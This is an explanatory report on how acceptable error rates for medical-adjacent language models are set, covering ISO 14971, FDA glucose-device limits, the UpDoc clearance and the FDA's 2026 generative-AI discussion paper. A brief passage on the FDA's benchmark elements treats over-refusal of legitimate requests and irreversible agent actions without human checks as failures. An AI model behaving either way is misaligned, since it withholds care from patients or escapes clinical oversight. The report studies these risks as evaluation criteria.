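# Who sets acceptable residual error rates for language models in clinical-adjacent use

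## What a residual error rate is and who could set it

Language models now answer questions about medicines, draft doctors' notes and talk with people in distress. A system's residual error rate is how often it still gives a wrong or unsafe output after the maker has trained, filtered and tested it, with all its safeguards in place. Somebody decides, with a number or by default, how high that rate may be for the product to go on sale, for a hospital to buy it, or for it to work with less supervision. An acceptance threshold is the value a measured rate has to meet at one of these points. Medical device regulation already has a procedure for such decisions. It is based on risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and an error rate is only one of the things that determine risk.

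### From a wrong answer to a harm

A man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a chatbot what he can take for a sore back. If the chatbot suggests ibuprofen without mentioning that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, it has made an error, but the error may or may not hurt him. He may already know about the interaction, ask a pharmacist, or read the packet. If he does take the tablets, he may be fine after two days, or he may end up in hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

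ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), has separate terms for the links in this chain. Harm is injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to the hazard. Here the wrong answer is the hazard, the hazardous situation begins when the answer reaches someone on warfarin who could act on it, and the harm is the bleed.

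ISO's companion guide, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), assigns probabilities to these links. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, and the probability of harm is P1 × P2. In the guide's example, the insulation on a wire inside a device cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1), the user switches the device on (0.1) and then removes the cover (0.1). The product of these probabilities is a P1 of 1 in 100,000. P2 is 0.1 for an unpleasant shock, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. The probability of death is therefore 1 in 100 million, although the initial fault has a probability of 1 in 100.

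A second example in the guide is closer to a chatbot. A maker of blood analysers assigns the wrong calibration values, a laboratory reports a glucose reading that is too high, and a clinician treats the patient based on that reading. People who know the machine estimate P1, and people who know the medicine estimate P2, for example by asking whether a clinician would notice that the result was wrong. Clinicians tend to question large errors but accept plausible ones. In *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels*, a set of slides for an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the radiation oncologist Danielle Bitterman (2024) similarly noted that a slight distortion by a language model may do more damage than a complete fabrication, because it is harder to spot. The man with the sore back has no laboratory or clinician to check the answer he gets, so the same error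 probably has a higher P2.

Chatbots can give factually inaccurate answers more than twice as often as unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, graders checked 120 answers, 24 from each of five chatbots. They found factual inaccuracies in 16 answers (13.3%) and safety risks in 7 (5.8%), all of which they rated as low. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave nine of the inaccurate answers and GPT-5.4 Thinking gave none, although 24 answers without an inaccuracy are still compatible with a true error rate of about 12%. These figures don't measure harm, because the graders judged text and did not follow patients.

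An unsafe response is a single output that graders judge could lead to harm, including by leaving something out, and graders differ. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians' agreement on the safety of health advice was between 0.44 and 0.50, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest that differences in the clinicians' own tolerance for risk may partly explain this. If so, graders have already made part of the decision about what is acceptable before anyone reports an error rate.

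### Clinical-adjacent use and three units of counting

The warfarin question is an example of clinical-adjacent use, meaning use that can affect someone's health without the model formally making a clinical decision. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, described many of the AI products entering hospitals as "clinical or clinically adjacent" in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* Besides health questions, the category includes AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and may leave out an allergy. It also includes draft replies to patients' messages that a nurse skims and sends, and conversations with people who are thinking about suicide.

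Some products used in these ways are regulated as medical devices, depending largely on their intended use, which is the purpose the maker states for the product. ISO defines a medical device by what the manufacturer intends it for, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The same model can therefore be a device under one label and a general assistant under another, even though a wrong answer would lead to a bleed in the same way under both.

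Anyone measuring errors also has to choose what to count. A response is one output of the model. An episode is one health problem or request from start to finish, which may span many responses. A user is one person over a stated period, such as a year. Suppose the man asks three follow-up questions, and the third reply mentions the bleeding risk. Counted by response, at least one of the four replies was unsafe. Counted by episode, the result depends on whether he took a tablet before the correction. Counted by user, the back pain is one of dozens of things he asks about in a year, and the measure is whether he received an unsafe answer, or was harmed, in any of them. The choice can change the error rate a great deal, because small chances of error add up over repeated use.

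ISO does not specify a unit for the probability of harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows it to be stated per use, per device, per hour of use or within a population. Its examples of what to tell patients about remaining risks use per-patient figures. After shock-wave treatment for kidney stones, for instance, about 10% of patients have blood in the urine or pain as fragments pass, and about 2% get a urinary infection. The 5.8% from the pancreatitis test is a share of responses, and converting it to a per-patient risk requires knowing how many questions people ask and what they do with the answers.

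### What ISO 14971 asks of the maker

Before anyone measures anything, the company's top management writes a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable, drawing on the law in each market, relevant standards, the state of the art and the concerns of users, clinicians and patients. The maker then derives criteria for the particular product from this policy and puts them in a risk management plan. The guide emphasizes this order because a maker that assesses first and writes its criteria afterwards may let the results shape the criteria.

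The maker then analyses the risks by describing the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as someone asking a fitness app about warfarin, listing the hazards and hazardous situations, and estimating severity and probability separately for each. Where data are thin, the guide favours rough levels based on expert judgement over a precise-looking number with little evidence behind it. Where nobody can estimate the probability, the maker judges the risk on severity alone. The guide's first example of this is software failure. A software fault has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often that will happen.

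Language models fit this scheme awkwardly. Their errors also depend on the input, but a tester can measure the error rate by putting thousands of questions to a model and counting the wrong answers. Researchers have mostly not studied what happens after a wrong answer. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which reported hallucination rates ran from 1.47% to 61.6%, and only one study analysed the risk to patients. Some studies do not measure errors at all. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* warns that an invented drug interaction could alter prescribing, yet only 2 of the 11 studies it reviewed had measured hallucinations or errors. When a maker can estimate only one of P1 and P2, the guide's cautious option is to assume the worst and set the other to 1.

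The maker then applies controls in a fixed order of preference. The first is safe design, such as having a medication model look up every pair of drugs in an interaction database before it answers. The second is protective measures, such as a filter that blocks any answer naming a blood thinner without a warning. The last is information for the user, such as a line advising people to ask a pharmacist. Too many warnings weaken each other. The maker has to verify that every control is in place and works, and check whether it creates a new risk. For example, a filter might block so much that people stop getting useful answers about their medicines.

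Residual risk is the probability and severity of harm that remain after controls. The maker compares each residual risk with the criteria in the plan. If one fails and further reduction is not practicable, the maker may still argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. Commercial advantage does not count as a benefit. (European law is stricter because it requires makers to reduce all risks as far as possible, as BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* points out.) Finally, the maker weighs the overall residual risk of the product against its benefits. The guide rules out adding the individual risks together, because they involve different harms and estimates of very different quality. A product can fail this step even when every risk is within its limit, if many are close to their limits. After release, the maker keeps collecting information and may have to revisit its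 judgement.

None of these steps contains a number for acceptable risk. ISO 14971 requires makers to establish objective criteria but, in ISO's words, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO confirmed the standard in March 2025 without a new edition, according to Genorma's *ISO 14971:2019* listing. The final draft of newer guidance for machine learning, issued by the Slovenian standards institute SIST as *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* (2026), separates the performance a model must reach from the criteria for acceptable risk, and calls for makers to set the performance target at the start of development. But the published version does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, according to ISO's summary (2026).

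### A risk matrix for medication questions

Makers often put their criteria into a risk matrix, a grid of severity against probability. The matrix below is for a model that answers medication questions. Its probability bands follow an example in the Bureau of Indian Standards guide, with the top two merged. The verdicts and all the figures that follow are invented. Harm counts as serious if it needs medical treatment and minor if it doesn't.

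| Probability of harm per answer | Minor harm | Serious harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Investigate | Reject | Reject |
| 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 1 in 1 million up to 1 in 100,000 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Suppose that 1 in 100 answers misses a drug interaction, and that 1 in 10 of those reaches a person who is taking one of the drugs and has the other available. P1 is then 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that 1 in 5 of these people take both drugs without anyone stopping them, and that of those who do, 1 in 5 get bruises or stomach pain, 1 in 50 have a bleed that needs treatment and 1 in 2,000 die. The probability per answer is then 1 in 25,000 for minor harm, 1 in 250,000 for serious harm and 1 in 10 million for death. All three fall in cells marked "Accept", so the model passes.

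If the maker, or somebody with power over the maker, moves the boundary between the second and third rows from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500,000, serious harm at 1 in 250,000 moves into the second row, where the verdict is "Reject". The model still gives the same answers, and the same people are harmed.

The same calculation can turn an acceptable risk into an acceptance threshold for the error rate. With these assumptions, the probability of serious harm is the error rate divided by 2,500. The model may therefore miss an interaction in just under 2.5% of its answers under the first boundary, and in no more than about 0.5% under the second. A company that announces a target of, say, 1% is making assumptions about how many people act on bad advice and how many of those get hurt, whether or not it has written them down. The threshold depends heavily on these assumptions. If the maker knows nothing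 about P2 and sets it to 1, the threshold under the original boundary drops to 1 wrong answer in 10,000.

This matrix lists risks per answer. Over ten million answers, the accepted risks come to about forty serious bleeds and one death. A maker could defend that total, perhaps by pointing to the bleeds that correct answers prevented, but it would be harder to defend than a serious-bleed risk of 1 in 250,000 per answer.

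Other scales also contain value judgements. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* scores the harms of medical language models from 0 to 10 and gives prevalence and severity equal weight. Misinformation gets an 8 for patients and a 7 for clinicians. Where studies disagreed, with hallucination rates of 1% in one setting and 60% in another, the scoring used the riskier setting. That rule is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it would be severe for deciding which products to allow onto the market, and somebody would have to justify using it that way.

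### Who could draw the line

Under ISO 14971 the maker sets the acceptable rate, but at least six other parties could. A regulator could publish a maximum rate or refuse products one at a time. At a January 2026 town hall on the FDA's new *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), officials explained that makers need not describe risk in numbers or follow ISO 14971, as long as they manage risk by some validated process. A state can permit a use within its borders and attach conditions. A buyer, such as a hospital or a national health service, can write a threshold into a contract if it can afford to check it. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that vetting one complex algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000, which is more than many hospitals can afford. A clinician decides whether to rely on a tool for a particular patient, a decision that ISO 14971 expressly excludes from its scope. A court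 can rule after an injury that someone took too little care, and other makers will take note of the ruling. The public also has views, and ISO acknowledges that people judge a risk differently when it seems involuntary or avoidable, or when it falls on a vulnerable group, but under the standard those views count only to the extent that the maker includes them in its policy.

These parties have no clear hierarchy, and each can assume that another has done the work. Hospitals may count on the clinician who reads the draft before it goes out. Bitterman warned the FDA's committee against relying on this check, because people tend to accept automatic suggestions they would not have come up with themselves, and listed the question of who is accountable for errors among the legal risks. Cohen estimates that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI, and that probably no state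 regulator does either. Hospitals may internally review the products they buy, but a chatbot that people use on their own phones gets no such review, so the threshold for the man with the sore back is whatever its developer set, if it set one.

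## A glucose monitor and an insulin app at the FDA

The FDA has published error limits for the home meters that people with diabetes use to measure blood glucose from a finger prick. The limits cover how far a reading may be from the true value, and how often. In December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, an app that talks with patients about their glucose and tells them how much insulin to take. No public document states how often the app may misunderstand patients. The same FDA division, Chemistry and Toxicology Devices, handles both kinds of product.

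### Limits for meters and sensors

The FDA's *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020) gives the current limits for home meters. A maker should show that 95% of results are within 15% of a laboratory measurement and that 99% are within 20%. At least 350 ordinary users test the meter by pricking their own fingers, with only the draft instructions as a guide, and at least a tenth of them have never used a meter. With exactly 350 results, up to 17 may be more than 15% off, and up to three of those may be more than 20% off.

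For each result off by more than 20%, the FDA also wants the maker to explain the cause and show why such errors would not endanger users "when billions of tests are performed". One percent of a billion readings would be ten million such errors. These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA may still clear a meter that does not meet them if another feature compensates. If a meter is unreliable at very low glucose, the maker can narrow its range so it displays "LOW" instead of a number, but it should normally still work between 50 and 400 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

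The FDA considers ISO's standard for home meters too weak, partly because of how it handles low readings. Klonoff, Parkes and Kovatchev tested meters against a similar rule, which accepts readings within 15% of the true value above 100 mg/dL and within 15 mg/dL below that. If the true value is 50 mg/dL, this rule accepts readings from 35 to 65, while the FDA's 15% band runs from 42.5 to 57.5.

A continuous monitor measures glucose every few minutes with a sensor under the skin, and can pass its readings to an automatic insulin pump. Its limits are binding. They are in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 862.1355, which the FDA adopted in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). Seven of the eleven limits concern the share of readings that are close enough to a laboratory value:

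| Sensor reading | Allowed distance from the laboratory value | Share of readings, lower 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | Above 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | Above 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | Above 70% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | Above 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | Above 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | Above 99% |
| Whole range | 20% | Above 87% |

Because of the confidence bound, a sensor has to score above these limits to pass. A sensor with 86% of its low readings within 15 mg/dL may still fail, because a worse sensor could produce that result by chance. The maker has to show with 95% confidence that the true share is above 85%. If readings were independent, a study with 200 low readings would need about 90% of them within 15 mg/dL, and a study with 2,000 would need a little over 86%. The limits for home meters have no such margin. A meter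 with three large errors in 350 readings passes, although its true rate of large errors could plausibly be as high as 2%.

The other four limits cover readings that show the opposite of the true glucose level or trend. When the sensor shows less than 70, no laboratory value in the study may be above 180, and when it shows more than 180, none may be below 70. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute while it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies with the directions reversed.

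The FDA wrote these limits in response to a single product, Dexcom's G6 sensor. Dexcom applied in December 2017, the agency classified the sensor in March 2018, and every later sensor of this type has to meet the same conditions. The G6's results probably influenced the numbers, but the FDA's order does not explain why a limit is 85% rather than 80%.

Products can also fail after they have met an error limit. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a safety warning and a recall notice for TRUE METRIX home meters, both dated 28 April 2026. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported an FDA warning that linked faulty glucose monitors to 7 deaths and more than 700 injuries, according to the consumer publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. A premarket study measures the error rate of the devices tested, and a later manufacturing fault can make other devices of the same model less accurate.

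### From a wrong reading to a wrong dose

How much a glucose error matters depends on what the person does next. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take one extra unit of insulin for every 40 mg/dL above 120 (an invented rule, but similar to real ones). If the patient's true glucose is 200, the right dose is 2 units. If the meter reads 15% high, at 230, the patient takes 2.75 units, which will probably do no harm. If it reads 40% high, at 280, the patient takes 4 units, twice the right dose. A patient whose true glucose is 60 needs sugar and no extra insulin. If the meter shows 190, that patient takes 1.75 units and may lose consciousness.

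An error grid puts this reasoning on a chart. The horizontal axis is the true value and the vertical axis is the reading, so a perfect meter would produce a diagonal line. Clinicians divide the chart into zones by the treatment each combination would lead to. William Clarke and colleagues at the University of Virginia published the best-known early version in 1987. Readings in zone A would lead to the right treatment, because they are within 20% of the true value or because both values are low. In zone B the error is larger but the resulting treatment is harmless. In zone C the patient corrects a level that needed no correction. In zone D the reading looks acceptable, so the patient fails to treat a dangerous level. In zone E the patient treats high glucose as low, or low glucose as high.

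Under the rules for continuous monitors, the sensor may not read above 180 when blood glucose is below 70, or below 70 when it is above 180. This essentially sets a limit of zero for errors in Clarke's zone E. The regulation doesn't contain a grid, but its structure is similar, with a fairly generous allowance for small errors, an allowance of 1% or 2% for large ones, and none for errors that reverse the treatment. In ISO 14971's terms, a grid is a rough estimate of how likely each error is to lead to harm, and it still depends on judgement. Joan Parkes and colleagues based the zones of a later grid, published in 2000, on a survey of 100 clinicians, and its boundaries differ from Clarke's.

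### Three grounds for an error limit

At a 2014 conference in Milan, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine settled on three grounds that can justify such numbers in laboratory medicine.

One basis for setting an acceptable error rate is the effect on patients' outcomes. Researchers compare how patients fare when a test is more or less accurate, in a trial or, more often, a simulation like the insulin example above. This basis is the closest to what people care about, but it only works if the test has a clear role in a treatment decision.

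Limits on a test's error can also be based on biological variation. The level of a substance in a healthy person's blood fluctuates, and a test whose error is small compared with these fluctuations adds little confusion. A common rule is that random error should be less than half of the variation within one person. The body keeps sodium very steady, so a sodium test has to be precise, but blood fats vary a lot from day to day, so their tests can be less precise.

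The remaining basis is the state of the art, meaning the best performance current technology can achieve. Laboratories can nearly always find out what that performance is, but they can't tell from it alone whether it is good enough.

The FDA's reasons for its home meter limits match two of these grounds. People use the results to make critical treatment decisions, so accuracy helps them avoid dosing errors, and the agency expects meters with available technology to meet the limits. It does not cite a study linking 15% to a particular number of injuries.

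These grounds apply unevenly to language models. A limit based on outcomes would be the most convincing, but it requires the missing data on what people do after a wrong answer. Biological variation has no direct counterpart. The closest is probably the disagreement between competent clinicians who answer the same question, and if a model's answers varied less than theirs, that would be some reason to consider it accurate enough. A limit based on the state of the art is easy to set, but somebody would have to keep revising it because models improve every few months.

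### How the FDA cleared UpDoc

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its maker applied for clearance on 29 September 2025, and the FDA cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). The FDA's database lists the app as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation written for software that predicts lung function.

By law, a new kind of device starts in the highest risk class, where the maker normally needs premarket approval. A maker can instead seek clearance by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA therefore judges whether the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate, which it can do without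 deciding how many errors are acceptable in general. If the predicate's maker never published an error rate, the new maker may not have to either.

UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator. The summary from UpDoc's maker, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes both products as software that works out a patient's next insulin dose from glucose readings, within a plan that a clinician sets up. It lists UpDoc's voice and chat interface as one of the key differences from d-Nav, whose users type their data on a keypad.

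The app uses a fixed algorithm to calculate insulin instructions from the doctor's settings. The doctor first chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose and what should happen when the patient reports certain symptoms. The patient then reports glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking, or connects a glucose meter that sends readings directly. The software's Conversation Service handles the conversation and works with its Clinical Service to support the treatment plan.

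Suppose the doctor prescribes 20 units of insulin at bedtime, to be raised by 2 units every three days while the average reading before breakfast is above the target of 80 to 130 mg/dL. After readings of 150, 160 and 170, the app will always raise the dose to 22 units. Unless the doctor specifies otherwise, a single change cannot exceed 20%, so the new dose must be between 16 and 24 units. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, much as a meter displays "LOW" when it cannot give a reliable number.

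The language model, if there is one, should therefore never choose a dose. Its most dangerous mistake is probably to pass on the wrong facts, as the consultancy Innolitics argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). If a patient says "sixty" and the app records 160, the algorithm will correctly apply the doctor's rule to the wrong number, and may raise the insulin dose instead of telling the patient to eat something sweet. This pair of values falls in zone D of Clarke's grid because a low level goes untreated. The 20% cap limits the damage, and a connected meter avoids this mistake, but neither helps if the app misses a symptom that the patient mentions in passing.

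It is not entirely certain whether the cleared version contains a language model. In June 2026 the company announced what it called the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform for real-time patient care, and described its language models as patient-facing. Innolitics notes that the announcement might concern a newer clearance that was not yet in the public database. The FDA's documents contain references to a conversational agent but none to a language model, although the press reported in 2024 that the company's technology used several language models, including GPT-4.

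### What the public record contains about UpDoc's errors

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists "Not applicable" under both non-clinical performance and clinical studies. UpDoc does not measure anything in blood, so the first entry may only mean that the usual laboratory instrument tests don't apply to it. The second is consistent with the maker's summary, which states that no clinical testing took place. Stanford researchers ran a randomized trial of a voice assistant for insulin between 2021 and 2022. Innolitics treats the trial as the origin of the product, but the maker did not present it as clinical evidence for this clearance.

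The maker submitted a usability study with patients and clinicians, and the FDA concluded that users could operate the app without errors that might compromise safety. The agency's summary omits the number of participants, how many mistakes they made and how many of them used the voice interface. The FDA also reviewed the maker's software test plans, evidence of testing "across anticipated use scenarios" and risk analysis. It found them acceptable but published no results from the software tests.

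The only numerical requirements in the summary concern future changes. The FDA authorized a change control plan that lets the company make certain updates without a new application, such as supporting another insulin, adding a way to import glucose readings or translating the app into Spanish or Mandarin. After each change, 100% of the automated software tests must pass. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and the rate of incorrect unit conversions must be zero. Most countries outside the US measure glucose in millimoles per litre. A reading of 7 in that unit equals 126 mg/dL, so an app that treated it as 7 mg/dL would be off by a factor of 18.

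Zero errors is a realistic target for unit conversion, because the code multiplies by a constant the same way every time. That target would be much harder to justify for a conversation. People mumble, correct themselves, and give yesterday's reading when the app asks for today's, and a language model may respond differently to the same words. An app that understands 300 test conversations without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a patient who talks to it once a day would have about four misunderstandings a year.

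The maker's summary lists the voice and chat interface among the features tested, and the company may well have measured how often the app records a wrong number and shown the FDA the result. But the public record doesn't show what the rate was, whether anyone set a maximum, or whether errors were counted per glucose value, per conversation or per patient. Doctors who prescribe UpDoc can't look up the rate in the FDA's documents, and patients can't compare it with how often people mistype their readings on a keypad, which would be a sensible benchmark. Another company can also name UpDoc as its predicate and argue that its own conversational agent is equivalent, even though outsiders don't know UpDoc's error rate.

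The FDA could set a limit here much as it did for sensors, because testers can compare a recording of what a patient said with what the app stored. A rule might require the app to store 99% of spoken glucose values exactly, with a confidence bound, and never to store a value below 70 as one above 180. Measuring this would not be difficult, but the 99% figure would need a justification on one of the Milan grounds.

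### Why a general chatbot needs no clearance

A person can also ask a general chatbot how much insulin to take before dinner. The chatbot may calculate the dose without a doctor's plan, a 20% cap or a lock. US law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. A company that offers a general assistant for writing, coding and answering questions doesn't claim any such purpose, so it doesn't need the FDA's permission to offer it.

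Congress also excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA updated its guidance on two of them in January 2026. One exclusion covers healthy-lifestyle software, such as an app that encourages people to sleep more or eat better, if it has nothing to do with a disease. If the app presents healthy habits as a way to help people live with type 2 diabetes, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), glucose meters and products whose outputs guide medication doses do not count as wellness products.

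The other exclusion covers software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions software must meet to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. It must work with ordinary medical information, give its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the reasons for them independently. Software that advises patients instead of professionals does not qualify, so it is a device. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin from carbohydrates, glucose and expected exercise.

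This is very close to what the chatbot does when someone asks it about dinner. Neither exclusion clearly covers that answer, so the chatbot avoids being a device only if its maker does not intend it for this purpose. The two guidance documents do not mention general chatbots. To decide whether something is a wellness product, the FDA considers its advertising, user interface and functions, as well as its stated purpose. If a company promoted its chatbot for adjusting insulin, the chatbot would probably be a device, even if the small print described it as a general assistant.

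The FDA sets no maximum error rate for decision support software that meets all four conditions. It recommends that makers describe their validation results in plain language, and it relies on the clinician to catch mistakes, though it warns in the same guidance that over-reliance on automated suggestions increases when a decision is urgent. In the January 2026 version, the agency also decided not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a clinician only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

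The rules can treat the same advice in three ways. Software that warns a pharmacist about taking ibuprofen with warfarin is generally not a device, because the pharmacist can check the source. Software sold to patients for the same purpose meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may not enforce the rules if it considers the risk low. A general chatbot is outside the definition, whether or not it gives a patient this warning, as long as its maker does not intend it for medical use.

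## The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI devices

The FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. It covers devices built on generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. The FDA proposes no maximum error rate. It suggests that makers set their own criteria before testing, and that they might compare their products with doctors.

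The FDA's discussion paper put 26 questions to the public, who had until 19 October to respond under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874. It is not guidance or policy and creates no expectations for future applications. The agency leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For AI devices in general, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance years later. In the meantime, it made policy through its decisions on individual products. It has few such decisions to build on for generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that no regulated device on the market used the technology, although UpDoc may be an exception.

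As Covington also notes, the FDA does not explain in the paper which functions count as devices. The regulatory status of general chatbots is therefore unchanged.

### How independently a device acts, and what a mistake could do

The FDA starts by placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, the software gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. At the next level it directs the user towards an action, above that it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts without supervision. The other axis is how much harm could result if somebody relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

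Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA ranks some examples by risk. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, presumably because a mistake means a few more days of itching. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information, because the user may be having a heart attack. Among software that acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because the stroke drugs can cause fatal bleeding.

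The regulatory consultant Adrienne Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971. The consequences axis corresponds to severity, and the independence axis to probability, because the more independently software acts, the fewer people can catch its mistakes. This probability is mainly P2, the probability that an error leads to harm. The grid does not include the error rate itself, so two apps that advise on chest pain occupy the same place even if one is wrong ten times as often. The grid can therefore help the FDA decide how much evidence to ask for, but not how low the error rate has to be. The agency has not specified the evidence either. Covington points out that the paper assigns no level of scrutiny to any region of the grid and does not connect the grid to the three risk classes in device law.

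The FDA is also considering whether the same function may be riskier for patients than for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable. It raises a similar point about generalists and specialists, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer would not make it less directive.

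### Exams first, then supervised practice

For ordinary software, the FDA has relied on tests of a representative sample of inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper as saying that with generative AI, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A glucose meter takes in a drop of blood and shows a number, so a tester can cover its whole range with a few hundred samples, but nobody can list everything a patient might type into a chatbot.

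The FDA is considering a competency-based approach that draws on a comparison with doctors, who are not tested on every possible patient either. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a device would first pass the equivalent of board exams and then go through something like supervised practice. In both stages, the maker would test the finished product as users will encounter it, including its instructions, filters and interface. A high score for the underlying model is not enough, because a badly designed filter or search tool can make a good model give bad answers.

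The FDA calls the first stage benchmarking. It covers ten elements, and the device's intended use and risk determine which of them apply:

- Three elements concern safety. The device has to recognize emergencies, stay within its purpose when users try to manipulate it, and admit uncertainty. False confidence on a contested medical point counts as a safety failure, and so does refusing too many legitimate requests.
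- Four concern clinical skill, namely medical knowledge, gathering information, handling numbers and communicating. The tests for numbers include unit conversions and doses adjusted for a patient's weight or kidney function.
- Two concern consistency. Testers repeat and rephrase questions, change the order of the information, and compare results across accents, dialects and levels of literacy.
- One applies only to agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. They should notice when a tool returns an error, and stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible.

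Clinical confirmation is the second stage, and the FDA lists five methods for it, from least to most rigorous. The maker can run the device on inputs from past patients. It can put the device into a working clinic and record the outputs without letting them affect care, which the agency calls shadow deployment. It can hire trained actors to play patients, or have clinicians judge how the device handled real cases. The last and most rigorous method is a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomized trial. The FDA would not necessarily require a prospective study for every device.

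A maker that uses only one of the lighter methods could learn how often its device is wrong, but not much about what happens after a wrong answer. Past patients can't react to an answer, nobody sees shadow outputs, and actors follow a script. Only a study that follows real users is likely to show whether someone like the man on warfarin would take the tablets after getting bad advice. Without such a study, the maker still has to guess P2.

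### A panel or a median clinician

According to Innolitics, the FDA expects device makers to specify their methods and acceptance criteria before testing. Answers should be graded against criteria drawn from clinical guidelines or validated by experts, and the graders should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. As under ISO 14971, setting the acceptance criteria early keeps the results from shaping them, but it doesn't determine whether the acceptable error rate should be 5%, 1% or 0.1%.

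A comparator can help with that choice. For open-ended outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted by Digital Health Insights. The device might then have to do at least as well as that comparator.

The two comparators can lead to very different thresholds. Suppose a panel agrees on the safe answers to 1,000 medication questions, and a device gives an unsafe answer to 30 of them. If the panel's consensus is the standard, the device has an error rate of 3%, and somebody still has to decide whether 3% is acceptable. Now suppose that practising doctors answer the same questions, and that the one in the middle of the ranking gives 40 unsafe answers. With this doctor as the comparator, the threshold is 4% and the device passes.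 (These figures are invented, and for most tasks nobody has measured the median clinician's error rate.)

In the terms of the Milan conference on laboratory tests, this threshold is based on the state of the art, which here means current human practice. It is easy to explain and seems fair, but about half of all clinicians do better than the median, and their patients would be less safe if a device that only matched the median replaced their doctor. Counting errors also doesn't measure how serious they are. If the doctor's 40 unsafe answers are mostly slightly wrong doses and the device's 30 are mostly missed bleeding risks, the device is probably more dangerous. The FDA's limits for glucose sensors address this by allowing no readings that would reverse the treatment, and a threshold for chatbots could include a similar rule.

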